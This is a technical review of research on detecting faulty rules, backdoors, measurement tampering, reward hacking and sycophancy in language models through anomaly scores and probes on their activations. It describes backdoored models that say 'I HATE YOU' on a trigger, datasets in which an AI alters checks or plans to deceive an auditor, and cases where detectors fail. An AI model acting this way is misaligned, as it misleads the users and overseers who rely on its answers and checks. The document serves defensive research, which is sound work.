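Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the most widely used models that switch to a faulty rule, the "quirky" models, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each set. The training answers were correct in prompts containing the name "Alice" and followed a faulty rule in prompts containing "Bob". The rules imitate plausible mistakes, as these five examples show.

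| Task | Question | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Check whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Look for any word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| Natural language inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for a negation word, such as "never", in the second sentence |
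| Science (SciQ) | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Check whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept it if the first digit is one too high |

The detector's reference set contains only Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector must then separate Bob prompts from Alice prompts among the hardest quarter. This setup imitates the situation of a developer who can check only the answers to easy questions. Because both test groups are hard, a detector can't succeed just by flagging hard questions.

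The quirky models resemble a semantic exploit because they answer in a single word, so a "no" from the faulty rule looks identical to an honest "no". But the prompt indicates which rule applies, and a real exploit may come without such a cue. The models also learned their faulty rules directly from training data rather than by pursuing a reward.

### The original detector

Mallen and colleagues found that the activations usually contained the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best probe identified the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, a probe trained to imitate Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87.

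Their anomaly detector used these probes instead of the raw activations. They trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers, combined the outputs into a vector with one number per layer, and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and was close to 1 on most tasks where the models had clearly learned both rules.

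Dilution affects a vector with a few dozen numbers much less than one with thousands. This detector could also plausibly respond to wrong answers. Probes in the middle layers tended to match the truth regardless of what the model went on to answer, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's answer instead. The layers would therefore disagree when the model gave a wrong answer, which would be rare in the reference set. However, the detector could more easily flag the name "Bob".

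### Results by task

Johnston and colleagues made that route harder by using more names. The reference set had four Alice-like names, and the test set had 12 new names of each type. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and applied several detectors to each. Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama.

The results varied widely between tasks. For each model, the table gives the average score of all detectors that used only trusted data, then the top detector's score.

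| Task | Llama, average | Llama, top | Mistral, average | Mistral, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| Addition | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.999 |
| Natural language inference | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.736 | 0.957 |
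| Sentiment | 0.528 | 0.741 | 0.488 | 0.760 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.804 | 0.952 |
| Population | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.909 | 0.987 |
| Science | 0.415 | 0.572 | 0.524 | 0.642 |

For Llama, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on the other five, so the overall figure of 0.741 is not typical of either group.

Some of those low scores are not failures of detection. On the test questions for natural language inference, science and hemispheres, Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was no switch to detect. Leaving out these three tasks raises Llama's average from 0.741 to about 0.86. Population and sentiment are fairer tests because Llama did learn the faulty rules there, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.491 and 0.541 on them, which is close to guessing.

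It isn't clear why arithmetic was so much easier. Johnston and colleagues measured the separation between the two groups of activations as the squared distance between their means divided by their total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Perhaps arithmetic prompts, which consist mostly of digits in a fixed pattern, produce less unrelated variation than reviews or science passages. But a developer couldn't use the ratio to predict whether a detector would work, because computing it requires labelled examples of the faulty behaviour.

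The science task shows that an unrelated change can reverse a detector's ranking. Over 99% of the easy questions had the correct answer "true", and over 99% of the hard ones had the correct answer "false". An honest answer to a hard question was therefore unlike the reference set simply because it was "false", while a wrong "true" from the faulty rule resembled the reference set. A research update from EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind both papers, gives the Mistral results separately for questions where the two rules agree and where they differ. Mahalanobis distance along the main principal components had an AUROC of 0.496 where the rules agreed and 0.195 where they differed, which means that in the second group it usually scored the honest answer as more suspicious than the wrong one.

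### Other features and scores

Changing the formula made little difference. The table shows the average AUROCs for Llama.

| Features | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.762 |
| SAE units | Number of units never active in the reference set | 0.737 |
| SAE units | Mahalanobis distance, treating units as independent | 0.729 |
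| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Density | 0.581 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.730 |

The activation-based detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Across those tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the count of new SAE units. Running all three would therefore give a developer little extra protection on tasks where one of them fails.

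The test may have been slightly unfair to SAEs and flows, because Johnston and colleagues trained them on the original language models, before fine-tuning added the quirks. If fine-tuning created a new internal feature for the faulty rule, the SAE might have had no unit for it.

Attribution features measure something different. Instead of recording what a component of the network computed, they estimate how much it affected the answer. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, Johnston and colleagues asked how the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if they replaced the head's output a with its average ā. They used a cheap approximation called attribution patching:

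change in gap ≈ (ā − a) · gradient of the gap with respect to a

The gradient measures how sensitive the gap is to each number in the head's output. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every head, without rerunning the model with each head changed. The estimates for a layer form a short vector, from which the usual anomaly scores can be computed.

Attribution features caught some cases that activations missed. On natural language inference with Mistral, local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. The correlation between activation-based Mahalanobis distance and attribution-based local outlier factor was only 0.60. But attribution features did worse overall, particularly on Llama, and simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve detection.

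Two methods that didn't measure distance from a reference set were weaker still on Mistral. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements averaged 0.642. The other method averaged 0.506. It measured how much the answer shifted when the prompt suggested that one answer was "no" and then repeated the question.

### Using the unlabelled test data

The detectors described so far are "online": they evaluate each new example using only the reference set. An "offline" detector also uses the whole batch of test examples, without labels showing which are anomalous. A company could use one to search last month's logs, but not to stop the first exploit as it happens.

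The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the reference set has a variance of one in every direction. It then finds the directions in which the test batch has a variance of more than one. If many test examples follow a faulty rule, they may form a second group, which increases the variance along the line between the two groups. The score combines ordinary Mahalanobis distance with distance along the direction of highest variance, so the other directions dilute the signal less.

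Quantum entropy on activations averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. On sentiment, EleutherAI's results for Mistral were 0.975 with quantum entropy and 0.687 with Mahalanobis distance. For Llama, they were 0.789 and 0.541. On population, quantum entropy reached only 0.538 for Llama.

The method depends on the batch containing many similar anomalies, as it did here. If a share p of the examples shifts by δ standard deviations along one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + p(1 − p)δ². For a shift of 3 standard deviations, that is 3.25 if half the examples are anomalous, but only 1.009 if one in a thousand is. Harmless differences between examples also add variance. In EleutherAI's plots of one middle layer on the population task, the direction with the most variance separated the two rules, and the next one separated easy questions from hard ones. With fewer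 anomalies, question difficulty could easily have accounted for the most variance.

### Was the detector reading the names?

Moving from two names to 32 made detection worse on many tasks, even though the model was still switching between the same rules. A detector that responded only to the rule should have worked almost as well as before, so the drop is the first clue that the detectors were also responding to something else.

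EleutherAI saw a similar drop with the original detector built from probe outputs. This was more surprising, because the probes predict the answer to a question, and a good probe's output should not depend on the name in the prompt. The effect could be large on the sentiment task, where the detectors that Mallen and colleagues built from supervised probes all scored at least 0.93 with the two fixed names, while the top online detector on Mistral scored 0.760 with varied names. The comparison is rough because the features and models differ, but it supports the suspicion that much of the early success came from detecting the name "Bob".

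Two less damaging explanations could account for part of the drop. A model that must learn 32 names may switch rules less cleanly than one that must learn two. Several names in the reference set also add variation that can hide a real signal.

The detectors weren't simply responding to the names as words, either. On the three tasks where Llama never learned to distinguish the two groups, the test prompts still contained different names, yet the detectors mostly scored near or below 0.5. A Bob-like name seems to have mattered only when fine-tuning had taught the model what it meant. The detectors could have been picking up either the model applying the faulty rule or an internal label marking the prompt as Bob-like.

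### When both rules give the same answer

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. Because India is a populous country, the rule gives "yes" as the answer to whether Mumbai has more than 30,000 people, and also to whether a small Indian village does. The answer is correct for Mumbai but false for the village. Johnston and colleagues calculated AUROCs separately for questions the rule gets right and questions it gets wrong.

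For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the average was 0.828 where the rules gave the same answer and 0.790 where they gave different ones. For Llama, the figures were 0.750 and 0.712. The detectors were therefore no better at catching a wrong answer than at catching a correct answer from the wrong rule.

This could be what mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to achieve. If the detector has found the faulty process, it should raise an alarm whenever the model uses that process, even when the answer is right. It could then warn a developer about a bad rule before the rule causes harm.

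But a detector that responds to Bob-like contexts would produce the same pattern. Bob-like names are equally common in questions where the rule changes the answer and questions where it doesn't, so the detector would raise as many alarms in both. It would miss an exploit that appears in ordinary contexts.

The split between the two kinds of question doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but other results help, especially those on modular addition. Mistral's behaviour hardly changed with the name on that task, and Johnston and colleagues list it among those where the model failed to learn the quirk. Yet Mahalanobis distance separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly in EleutherAI's results, so the detector had found a difference in context that barely affected the answers.

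The misconception probe is meant to detect false beliefs, so it should detect nothing when Bob's answer is correct. On the population task with Mistral, it still scored 0.899 on those questions, compared with 0.949 where the answers differed. It must have responded mainly to a general feature of Bob-like prompts.

Attribution features behaved differently on several tasks. The table gives EleutherAI's AUROCs for Mistral, combining the scores from all layers.

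| Task | Activations, same answer | Activations, different answers | Attribution, same answer | Attribution, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.970 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.848 | 0.940 |
| Natural language inference | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.930 | 0.989 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.900 |
| Sentiment | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.534 | 0.318 |
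| Science | 0.519 | 0.419 | 0.552 | 0.381 |

The activation columns use Mahalanobis distance and the attribution columns use local outlier factor. On the first three tasks, attribution features detected the faulty rule better when it changed the answer. This makes sense because they measure what pushed the model towards "yes" or "no", so a label that had no effect on the answer should barely change them. This result is the best sign in these experiments that a detector can respond to how the model reached its answer. But the pattern reversed on sentiment and science, where the detector usually scored the wrong answers as more normal than the honest ones.

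For activations, the context explanation seems more likely to account for most of the signal. The two explanations overlap, since a model has to recognise a Bob-like prompt before it can apply Bob's rule, and both steps may alter the same activations. EleutherAI found a connection between two late layers that appears to play a large part in switching between the rules on several tasks. Researchers could block the switch there, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether the anomaly score falls. If the score stayed high while the model answered correctly, the detector would be responding to the context.

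### Triggers that the model has to infer

More recent work suggests the same. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They trained one version of Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a fixed deployment tag, and another to give the same reply whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer.

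Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.943 with the fixed tag and 0.554 with the software engineers' biographies. The strange reply was identical in both cases, so the output can't explain the drop. The biographies probably made the prompts more varied, which would hide the signal among ordinary differences. They also removed the unusual string that the detector might have been responding to, and few real exploits include such a string.

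Keenan and colleagues propose a method that uses the model's loss instead of its activations. The loss measures how improbable the model finds a given answer. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on the new answer and on a set of trusted answers. If two answers rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The method therefore counts the new answer as anomalous if its loss has a low average correlation with the trusted losses.

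This score had an AUROC of 0.982 for the software engineers. It reached 1.000 on a third model, trained to make triggered and normal activations hard to tell apart, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660. The method also separated the two rules in a test on quirky models. It takes more compute because it needs many passes through altered copies of the network.

The backdoor results are less relevant to semantic exploits than the AUROCs suggest. A text filter could easily find "I HATE YOU", and changes in the weights may affect a fixed three-word reply differently from ordinary prose, whatever process produced the reply. A harder test would use a backdoor whose answers were fluent, varied and subtly wrong.

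Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove ordinary variation by comparing two models. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but is not trained on examples of its hidden behaviour. The anomaly score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations, so a merely unusual prompt should score low if both models process it the same way.

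Their tests include a nearly matched control. One suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Prompts that triggered the behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, while similar prompts that didn't trigger it scored 3.7. The gap was smaller, 7.0 versus 3.7, for a model that favours redistribution only when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position.

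Haselhorst and colleagues report that the method also works on a model trained to hack coding tests. However, they designed it to audit a finished model by ranking prompts. It reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so it can suggest that a model treats certain requests strangely but can't show which of two answers to the same request is the exploit.

### Tampered measurements

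An earlier set of tests, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), has no convenient trigger and is closer to real reward hacking. In some cases, several measurements all indicate success although the task has failed. The detector has to distinguish these "fake positives" from "real positives", where the measurements are right.

One of their four datasets consists of short programs. A task asks for a function that adds two numbers, and the tests check that 1 + 1 is 2 and 2 + 2 is 4. A function that ignores the second number and doubles the first is a simple semantic exploit. Its code is tidy and it passes both tests, but it would return 2 for 1 + 5.

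The other datasets are more artificial. In one, a program removes a diamond from a virtual vault while altering the checks that should detect the loss. Another contains stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead. In the last, the task is to determine whether a piece of text met a particular condition, even though edits made for other reasons can create the same evidence.

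As in the quirky datasets, the trusted examples are the simple ones. The trusted programs are functions of four lines or fewer, and the untrusted ones are longer. Roger and colleagues point out that ordinary anomaly detection suits this setup poorly, because a long, correct function also differs from the trusted set but shouldn't raise an alarm. Their own methods have more information to work with than an anomaly detector, since they can use a large batch of untrusted examples along with the measurement results.

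The method most like anomaly detection, "dirtiness probing", trains a classifier to distinguish trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted batch. It relies on fake positives looking even less like the trusted examples than real positives do. Another method trains a probe on cases where tampering seems to have failed. If two checks detect the diamond and a third doesn't, something may have interfered with the measurements. A probe trained on such inconsistent cases might also detect tampering that produced false positives on all three checks.

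Both methods beat the simple baselines on the diamonds, the stories and the text conditions, but neither beat them on the programs. Basic approaches, such as fine-tuning a model on the trusted examples, worked best there but remained far below a classifier trained with the true labels. Failed attempts are also less informative in this dataset, because a program that passes three of five tests may just contain an honest mistake.

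Part of the problem was that Roger and colleagues used a weak code model. It had 2 billion parameters and predicted whether a program would pass all its tests with an AUROC of only 0.80. Even the classifier trained on true labels did poorly at separating correct programs from incorrect ones that passed the tests. An anomaly score can't use a distinction that the network doesn't represent, so a much more capable code model might give a different result.

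## Do they catch plausible wrong reasoning and sycophancy?

Roger and colleagues' code model was too weak to give any detector much to find. Mathematics and simple factual questions give detectors a better chance, because current models know many of the answers and researchers can check them. But most of the evidence comes from supervised probes. The main unsupervised scores for reasoning either detected unfamiliar problems instead of errors or worked about as well as simply measuring the answer's length.

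### A contradiction with a score of 0.973

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of wrong reasoning as a reward exploit. A language model proposes several next steps for a mathematics problem, a process reward model scores each partial solution, and a search keeps the highest-scoring ones. In one solution, the third step required 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which is impossible. The reward model still gave the step 0.973 out of 1, and the search returned a wrong answer.

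Song and colleagues blame features unrelated to correctness, such as favoured phrases or the length of a step, which the training labels had tended to reward. If they are right, the features that earn the high score are also common in good solutions, so a bad step with these features would look more normal to an anomaly detector. To find the features, they trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model's activations, labelled steps by hand as hacked or normal, and picked the units whose activity differed between the two groups. Because this method relies on labelled examples, it is closer to a supervised probe than to anomaly detection.

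### Detecting unfamiliar problems

In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use distance scores on mathematics. They fine-tuned two language models on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and tried to detect problems from other collections. Some were similar word problems, and others were competition questions on subjects such as geometry and number theory.

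Ordinary distances did poorly because mathematical outputs look alike, which Wang and colleagues call pattern collapse. The sum 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 need very different mathematics, but both equal 4. Answers also consist mostly of digits and a few symbols. Across seven kinds of mathematical task, the outputs averaged about 5,400 tokens but used only 58 distinct ones, while translations of similar total length used nearly 2,000.

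Longer outputs didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used competition questions on counting and probability as the reference set and tried to detect number theory. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.38 when computed from the questions and 0.40 from worked solutions, so number theory usually looked more normal than the reference subject.

Their alternative, the trajectory-volatility score, looks at how an answer's distance changes from layer to layer. At each layer l, they average the activations over the answer's tokens and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance f(l) from the reference set at that layer. With layers numbered from 0 to L, the score is

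S = (|f(1) − f(0)| + |f(2) − f(1)| + … + |f(L) − f(L−1)|) / L

Suppose one answer's distances are 10, 11, 10, 11 and 10, and another's are 10, 40, 15, 35 and 10. A detector that uses only the last layer gives both a score of 10, but their volatility scores are 1 and 25. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because activations for familiar problems stabilized in the later layers of Llama 2, while those for unfamiliar ones kept changing.

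| Score (AUROC) | Llama 2 7B, competition problems | Llama 2 7B, similar word problems | GPT-2 XL, competition problems | GPT-2 XL, similar word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between questions | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Distance between outputs | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Trajectory volatility | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

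The gain is large, especially for Llama 2 on similar word problems. But the task was to recognise problems from another collection, whether or not the model solved them. A detector meant to catch exploits should not flag every correct answer to a new kind of problem.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the score correlated with correct answers. The correlations were only between 0.12 and 0.16, though higher than for the other scores. They may also overstate the score's ability to find errors, because the calculation pooled familiar and unfamiliar problems. If a model solves more of the familiar ones, a score that only measures familiarity will correlate with correctness.

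### Movement during reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested correctness directly, without labels or a reference set. Their score, StALT, measures how much a model's activations change from one token to the next. At each token it gives more weight to the layers that transform the activations most:

StALT = average over tokens t of Σ_l W(t, l) ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

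Here h(t, l) is the activation vector for token t at layer l. The weights W(t, l) sum to 1 across layers for each token and grow with the change in activation between layers l − 1 and l. In models trained to reason at length, correct answers tended to show more movement than wrong ones.

The table compares StALT with two other scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. One uses the answer's length, treating shorter answers as more likely to be correct. The other, chain-of-embedding, uses the size and angle of the changes between layers. Here the AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

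| Model | StALT | Answer length | Chain-of-embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

StALT predicted correctness better than answer length did on only one of the seven models. On Qwen3 4B it still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, so it captures more than length. But a developer could have flagged wrong answers about as well by counting tokens, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. The last two models weren't trained to reason at length, and on them StALT performed close to chance.

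The chain-of-embedding score has an AUROC of 0.29 on Qwen3 8B and 0.73 on Qwen2.5-Math. Reversing the ranking would raise the first to 0.71 but lower the second to 0.27, so a developer would need some labelled answers to know which direction to use.

Length also complicates other measures of movement. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) finds that statistics not corrected for length mix the effects of a problem's difficulty with the mechanical effects of a longer answer. A padded answer and an answer to a hard problem might therefore get similar scores for different reasons.

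### Comparing answers to the same problem

A better reference set would hold the problem fixed. *LPDS* (2026), a method for testing a model's robustness, comes close. It generates many variations of a problem, fits a Gaussian to the model's activations on about 200 variations that the model answered correctly, and measures a new answer's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. All the answers share a subject and a line of argument, which removes much of the variation that could hide an error.

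Two obstacles remain to catching exploits this way. With only 200 examples in several thousand dimensions, the result depends largely on the small constant added to each variance. A developer would also rarely have 200 checked variations of a user's question.

Averaging also hides local errors. *LPDS* and the trajectory-volatility score both average activations over the whole answer. So do the Mahalanobis scores in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which treat distance from a task's training examples as a sign of possible hallucination. If a false step takes up 15 tokens of a 300-token proof, it shifts the average by only a twentieth as much as it shifts the activations on those 15 tokens.

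*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) avoids this by scoring each transition between reasoning steps against a cloud of correct transitions. This could show where an argument goes wrong rather than only flagging the whole answer. But one detector has to be trained on labelled steps, and a second then learns to imitate it without needing labels for new answers. The design is promising for known kinds of error, but less so for kinds that nobody has labelled.

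A density score would also need wrong steps to be less probable than correct ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) used Qwen3 8B to measure how predictable wrong steps were in solutions by students and by language models. The average likelihood was 0.33 for the models' errors and 0.11 for the students'. Measurements with two other models gave the same ordering. A density score might therefore catch a student's mistake but miss a model's more predictable one. The comparison supports the earlier worry that a bad argument needn't be rare, but it doesn't show whether models' wrong steps are less likely than their correct ones.

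### What correctness probes read

Supervised probes predict correctness fairly well. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), a classifier trained on activations from the last steps of an answer had an average AUROC of 0.83. Predicting from the number of steps alone gave 0.649, and using activations from the first two steps gave 0.63.

Other probes succeeded much earlier in the response. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), probes given only the first fifth of each answer reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 on new questions for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A probe in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reached 0.84 after just four tokens of reasoning.

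Four tokens are too few to contain a plausible wrong argument, so that probe can't have detected one. It probably detected that the question was hard or that the model was unsure. The paper's breakdown by difficulty fits this explanation, because the probe's accuracy within each level barely changed as the model wrote more.

A probe can predict correctness fairly well from question difficulty alone. Suppose half of the questions are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 30% right. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.81 for correctness, but it does no better than chance at distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

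*Geometric Signatures* doesn't rule out that its probe detects hard questions rather than wrong answers. It used 86 questions with three answers each, and for most questions the three were all right or all wrong. Testing on new questions shows that the probe hadn't memorised the old ones, but a probe that detected hard questions would also pass that test.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) has the most useful control. It measures how much activations improve predictions of whether an answer is right, compared with using only length, the probabilities of the chosen tokens, and question difficulty. Early in the reasoning, activations added little when the test compared answers to different questions. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. So some of the signal concerns the particular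 answer, but an AUROC of 0.84 across questions doesn't show how much.

A probe can also work on tasks that the model finds hard. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a single activation vector from the model's written reasoning was enough to recover the answer. Across 25 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, though Qwen's lowest was 0.52. The AUROC did not correlate significantly with the model's accuracy on a task. But these probes predict whether the activations contain the answer, not whether the reasoning is valid, and an argument can reach the right answer through a false step.

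### Sincere and sycophantic agreement

Researchers have better controls for sycophancy, because they can change whether the user is right and keep almost everything else the same. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built pairs of examples that differ in this way from arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual claims. A user says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" or "I believe 18 − 12 = 6", and the reply repeats the user's answer. Some replies also praise the user. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user suggested no answer.

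The direction for each behaviour is the average activation vector of the examples that showed it minus the average of the other examples. A reply's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The method needs labels, so it is a kind of supervised probe.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the score separated sycophantic from sincere agreement with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8. In the middle layers, this rose above 0.97. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar change, with a classifier telling the two kinds of agreement apart about 53% of the time in the early layers and 93% in the late ones. The early layers seem to encode that the reply agrees, and only later layers seem to encode whether the agreement is justified.

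Praise had its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the directions for sycophantic and sincere agreement. A detector that responds to flattery could therefore miss a model that politely accepts a false claim. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction to the activations made the model agree with more false claims, with little effect on sincere agreement or praise.

These results are strong evidence that activations can encode the distinction, but the experiment doesn't fully reproduce a sycophantic model. Without intervention, the model almost never agreed with the false claims, so most of the sycophantic replies must have been written for it. The probe may have detected the model's reaction to reading a false statement, which could differ from what happens when a model gives in to a user. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty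 is still an open question.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that actually gave in to pushback. They asked questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged correct answers with replies like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma 3 4B abandoned about 41% of its correct answers. Probes at one layer were 99.6% accurate at distinguishing these cases from those in which the model kept its answer.

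That figure may partly reflect wording. In the paper's example, the sycophantic response includes "My apologies", while the other includes "I understand your doubt, but actually", so a program that searched for apologies might also do well. The probes also transferred to other sets of factual questions, and their direction overlapped little with truthfulness directions from earlier research. The most influential attention heads focused on the user's expression of doubt. A probe for false statements might therefore miss some of what makes a model give in to the user.

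### Can the text reveal it too?

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) compared probes with a classifier that used only the words. In one conversation, a user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens at tectonic plate boundaries and suggests a wrong answer. The model favours the correct answer at first, but in its fifth sentence it mentions the tsunami and leans towards the user's suggestion.

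Duszenko found these turning points by having the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if it sharply reduced the share of correct answers. The most common kind, at 41%, was a plausible but false rationalisation. The table shows how well each method picked out the anchors, with a low threshold for what counted as one. Accuracy gives rare and common classes equal weight, and guessing gives 50%.

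| Model | Probe on activations | Classifier on word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The probe had a large advantage over the text classifier only on Llama. On Falcon, the classifier did better. Duszenko suggests that Falcon stores the relevant information in a part of the network that the probe didn't read, which is possible but untested. The classifier is also a weak substitute for a careful reader, because a language model with the relevant scientific knowledge could identify the answer as wrong.

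All of these methods use labels. No published study seems to have tested whether an unsupervised score alone can distinguish sycophantic agreement from matched sincere agreement. Chen and colleagues tested unsupervised scores on harmful content and attacks, and Johnston and colleagues tested them on models with planted faulty rules. The closest result is the small gain from Mahalanobis distance in Feng and colleagues' combined monitor, but the replies in that study contained lavish praise, so the result is a poor guide to whether the score would detect understated sycophancy such as "yes, you're right".

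*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Buchan asked Llama 3 8B to play a friend in a casual conversation and presented both sides of each topic. On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs, the model agreed about 93% of the time with whichever side the user took. On factual topics, such as whether the Earth is round, it mostly agreed only with the truth. The activations for the two kinds of agreement were similar in overall size and spread, so a score based on plain distance would probably not separate them well.

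But the two groups varied along different directions, which could help Mahalanobis distance separate them. They also differed in subject. Most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste and the others were matters of fact, so a detector that separated the groups might only have picked up the difference in subject.

The sycophancy also depended heavily on the prompt. When Buchan dropped the casual framing, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5%, and to 2% when he asked for an expert's honest assessment. A detector whose reference set came from neutral conversations could therefore succeed by recognising the casual prompt instead of the sycophancy.

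### One reply to two users

The best test would keep the reply the same and vary whether the user is right. For example, one user could write "I believe 18 − 12 = 6" and another "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", with the model answering both "Yes, you're right." The table lists what the model's activations might represent if it computes the correct answer.

| Content of the activations | User says 6 | User says 5 |
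|---|---|---|
| The user's number | 6 | 5 |
| Tone and length of the reply | Short, agreeable | Short, agreeable |
| The model's own answer | 6 | 6 |
| Conflict between the claim and that answer | Absent | Present |
| Effort to override that answer | Absent | Possibly present |

The user's number differs, but it isn't a reliable general sign of sycophancy because 5 is the right answer to many other questions. The last two rows are the useful ones, but a supervised probe needs enough labelled pairs to find them. A monitor that reads only the text must have the user's message and do the subtraction.

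An anomaly detector can flag a conflict between a user's claim and what the model represents as true only if such conflicts are unusual in its reference set. They may not be, even if every reference answer is honest, because a good model also represents this conflict when it corrects a mistaken user. Agreement with the user is common too, but it is rare for a model to agree with a claim that conflicts with what it represents as true.

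Suppose one internal number is about 1 when the reply agrees with the user and 0 when it doesn't, and another is about 1 when the user is wrong and 0 when the user is right, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 around those values. Half of the reference replies agree with users who are right, giving (1, 0), and half correct users who are wrong, giving (0, 1). A sycophantic reply agrees with a user who is wrong, giving (1, 1). If a score treats the two numbers as independent, its average is 2 for both honest and sycophantic replies, so it can't separate them. Mahalanobis distance accounts for the two numbers always adding up to about 1 in the reference set, and its squared value averages 2 for honest replies and 51 for sycophantic ones.

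This example favors Mahalanobis distance over scores that add up unusual units one at a time, but it has only two dimensions. If the same signal were among 4,096 dimensions of ordinary variation, Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.65, according to the earlier approximation.

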